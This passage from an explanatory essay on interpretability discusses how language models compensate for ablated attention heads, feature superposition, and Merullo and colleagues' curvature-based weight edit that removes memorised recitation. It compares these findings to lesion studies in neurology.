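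They also found repair after removing heads in the very last layer, where no later part could take over. The cause was normalisation. Before a transformer computes the logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

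change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other part of the model has compensated for its removal. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to normalisation, but they describe this once as a share of the head's effect and once as a share of the repair, and treat it as a rough guide.

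The method of removal affects this artefact. Setting the output of one closely examined head to zero shrank the stream on every token in the sample, while replacing that output with the head's output from other text shrank it on 91% of them. Several of the experiments on aphasia-like deficits set parts of the model to zero, which may have disturbed the stream more than losing those parts' information alone would have.

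Repair can also come from a part like C in the table, which normally cancels some of what A adds. Once A is gone, C has less to cancel. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this repair to a few hidden units in the last feed-forward layer. In one Llama model with seven billion weights, a single unit out of 11,008 often restored a tenth or more of the effect of the head they removed. The units responsible differed between prompts, so they don't look like a dedicated back-up system.

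Such cancelling also happens in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. Changing how much a layer adds also changes how strongly the next layer opposes it. Removing a layer should therefore remove some of that opposition too, so the model would lose less than the layer had added.

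Some compensation does seem to involve one part taking over another's function. In a task where a model has to repeat the right name from earlier in a sentence, certain heads copy the name only after researchers remove the heads that usually do so. Rushing and Nanda found that these back-up heads also copy names in some ordinary text. They speculate that a head that copies a name also produces a signal that the name has been copied, and that later heads copy it only when that signal is missing. They also note that some basic heads don't appear to have any replacement.

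Compensation also violates the locality assumption that people rely on when they reason from a deficit. In Farah and McClelland's network, the violation made damage look more extensive than it was. Compensation can instead make a lesioned part look less important than it is.

### Features that share units

Another drawback of removing single units is that one unit may serve many purposes. Many researchers think language models represent a feature, such as "is a city" or "is in French", as a direction, like those that steered models towards aphasia-like text. Suppose four units hold four features, and each feature gives every unit an activation of +½ or −½.

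| Feature | Pattern over the four units | Left after removing unit 1 | Left after removing the direction of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | + + + + | 75% | 0% |
| F2 | + + − − | 75% | 100% |
| F3 | + − + − | 75% | 100% |
| F4 | + − − + | 75% | 100% |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by that unit's value in the feature's pattern and adding the products. Each unit supplies a quarter of the sum, so removing unit 1 weakens all four features. Removing the direction of F1 destroys only F1, because the patterns are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying any two of them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero.

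Four units have room for only four perpendicular patterns, but a layer can hold more features than it has units if their patterns are only nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition. Large layers have plenty of room for it because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of a typical model. If a feature has a cosine of c with some direction, removing that direction leaves 1 − c² of the feature's strength, so a feature with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 99%.

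This crowding causes interference. When a layer reads a feature with a strength of 1 while 100 other features are active at full strength, their random overlaps add an error with a standard deviation of about √100/64, or 0.16. With 4,000 other features active, the error would be about as large as the feature itself. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are active at a time.

In such a layer, removing one unit takes a tiny amount from thousands of features, and removing many units harms abilities that share nothing but those units. Removing a direction can be much more selective, but only if researchers have found the direction that the model uses. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers partly because they saw no settled way to group units into meaningful parts. Because of the corrections between neighbouring layers, a feature that researchers find in one layer's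 output may also be partly cancelled by the next layer.

### Less recitation, nearly intact reasoning

Models can recite some passages from their training data word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed most of this ability from OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights, by deleting directions in its weights. A direction in the weights is a pattern of change to a whole matrix, unlike a direction in the model's activity. It produces one pattern of output from one pattern of input.

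They chose the directions by curvature, which is how steeply the model's error rises as the weights move from their current values. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. Each of these directions has an average curvature of 0.1 across the passages. A direction that helps a little with every passage, with a curvature of 5 each time, has an average of 5. Ranking by average curvature therefore places widely shared directions above those that matter a lot to only a few passages.

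To find the directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. They then wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of piece ij is about λᵢμⱼ

Here vⱼ is an input pattern, uᵢ is an output pattern, and Cᵢⱼ is the size of the piece. The number μⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the text, and λᵢ measures how strongly the error depends on the output pattern. In the "gate" and "up" matrices of three late layers, they kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

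Given a 64-token prompt from each of a set of memorised passages, the model reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly for 99.9% of the passages before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations, exact completion of the last eight tokens fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table compares these results with those for other abilities.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
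| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit impaired the model's arithmetic more than its reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote down the right sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of examination questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

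Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or may calculate with precise machinery that is rarely needed for other text. Either would rely on directions with low average curvature. The model also lost rare facts more easily than common ones. Accuracy fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

The contrast between recitation and reasoning is a single dissociation, and the two tests are not equally demanding. Mild general damage could drastically reduce exact recitation. A model with a 93% chance of getting each token right would complete a 48-token passage exactly only about 3% of the time. A more lenient score, which allowed a quarter of the tokens to differ, fell almost as far, to 8.8%, but one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of a passage. The edit did make the model somewhat worse at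 predicting ordinary text. The difference between mathematics and computer science is harder to explain by general damage, because the model started with similar scores on both.

Merullo and colleagues also searched for the layers and the amount of deletion that best balanced less recitation against good general performance. They tested the result on new passages and on quotations that had played no part in the search, so the loss of recitation is not limited to the passages they used. The choice of layers is weaker evidence of where memorised text is stored because, as with editing facts, edits in more than one place can work. A different edit, in layer 21, ignored curvature and removed the weakest components of the matrices. It reduced exact recitation to 3.0% for passages and 17.5% for quotations, with about the same damage to ordinary prediction.

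### Whether a direction is a local seat

A local seat is a bounded part of the system dedicated to a given ability. Whether a direction can be one depends on what counts as a part. The argument for counting directions is that a unit's position in a network is arbitrary, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes nothing. In the residual stream, even the division into units is largely arbitrary. Rotating every pattern of activity, together with the matrices that read and write them, would leave the model's answers the same, given small adjustments to the normalisation. After the rotation, a feature that had been spread over 4,096 units could lie on a single one. It would be odd if that made the feature local, because the model would behave exactly as before.

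This argument is weaker inside a feed-forward layer, where the model applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. Rotating the activity would therefore change the output, so the units are real parts of the mechanism.

One argument against counting a direction as a place is that, in the original inference, a place meant the site of an injury. If an ability depended on a direction spread over a whole area of cortex, a stroke there would also weaken thousands of other directions, so no stroke could remove that one alone. Directions are also very easy to find, because comparing almost any two sets of texts yields one, whether or not the model uses it. In the aphasia experiments, removing a random direction had almost the same effect as removing the chosen one.

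The case against calling a direction "local" seems stronger. A direction may well be dedicated to one ability, which may be all that matters to someone editing a model. But a neurologist could not point to it on a scan, and damage to any group of neighbouring units would miss most of it.

The directions that Merullo and colleagues deleted don't qualify on either view, because they don't serve only recitation. Deleting them also harmed arithmetic and the recall of rare facts. In layer 22, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The specialisation is graded, much as it is in Plaut's two pathways, but it lies in patterns of weights rather than in separate groups of connections.
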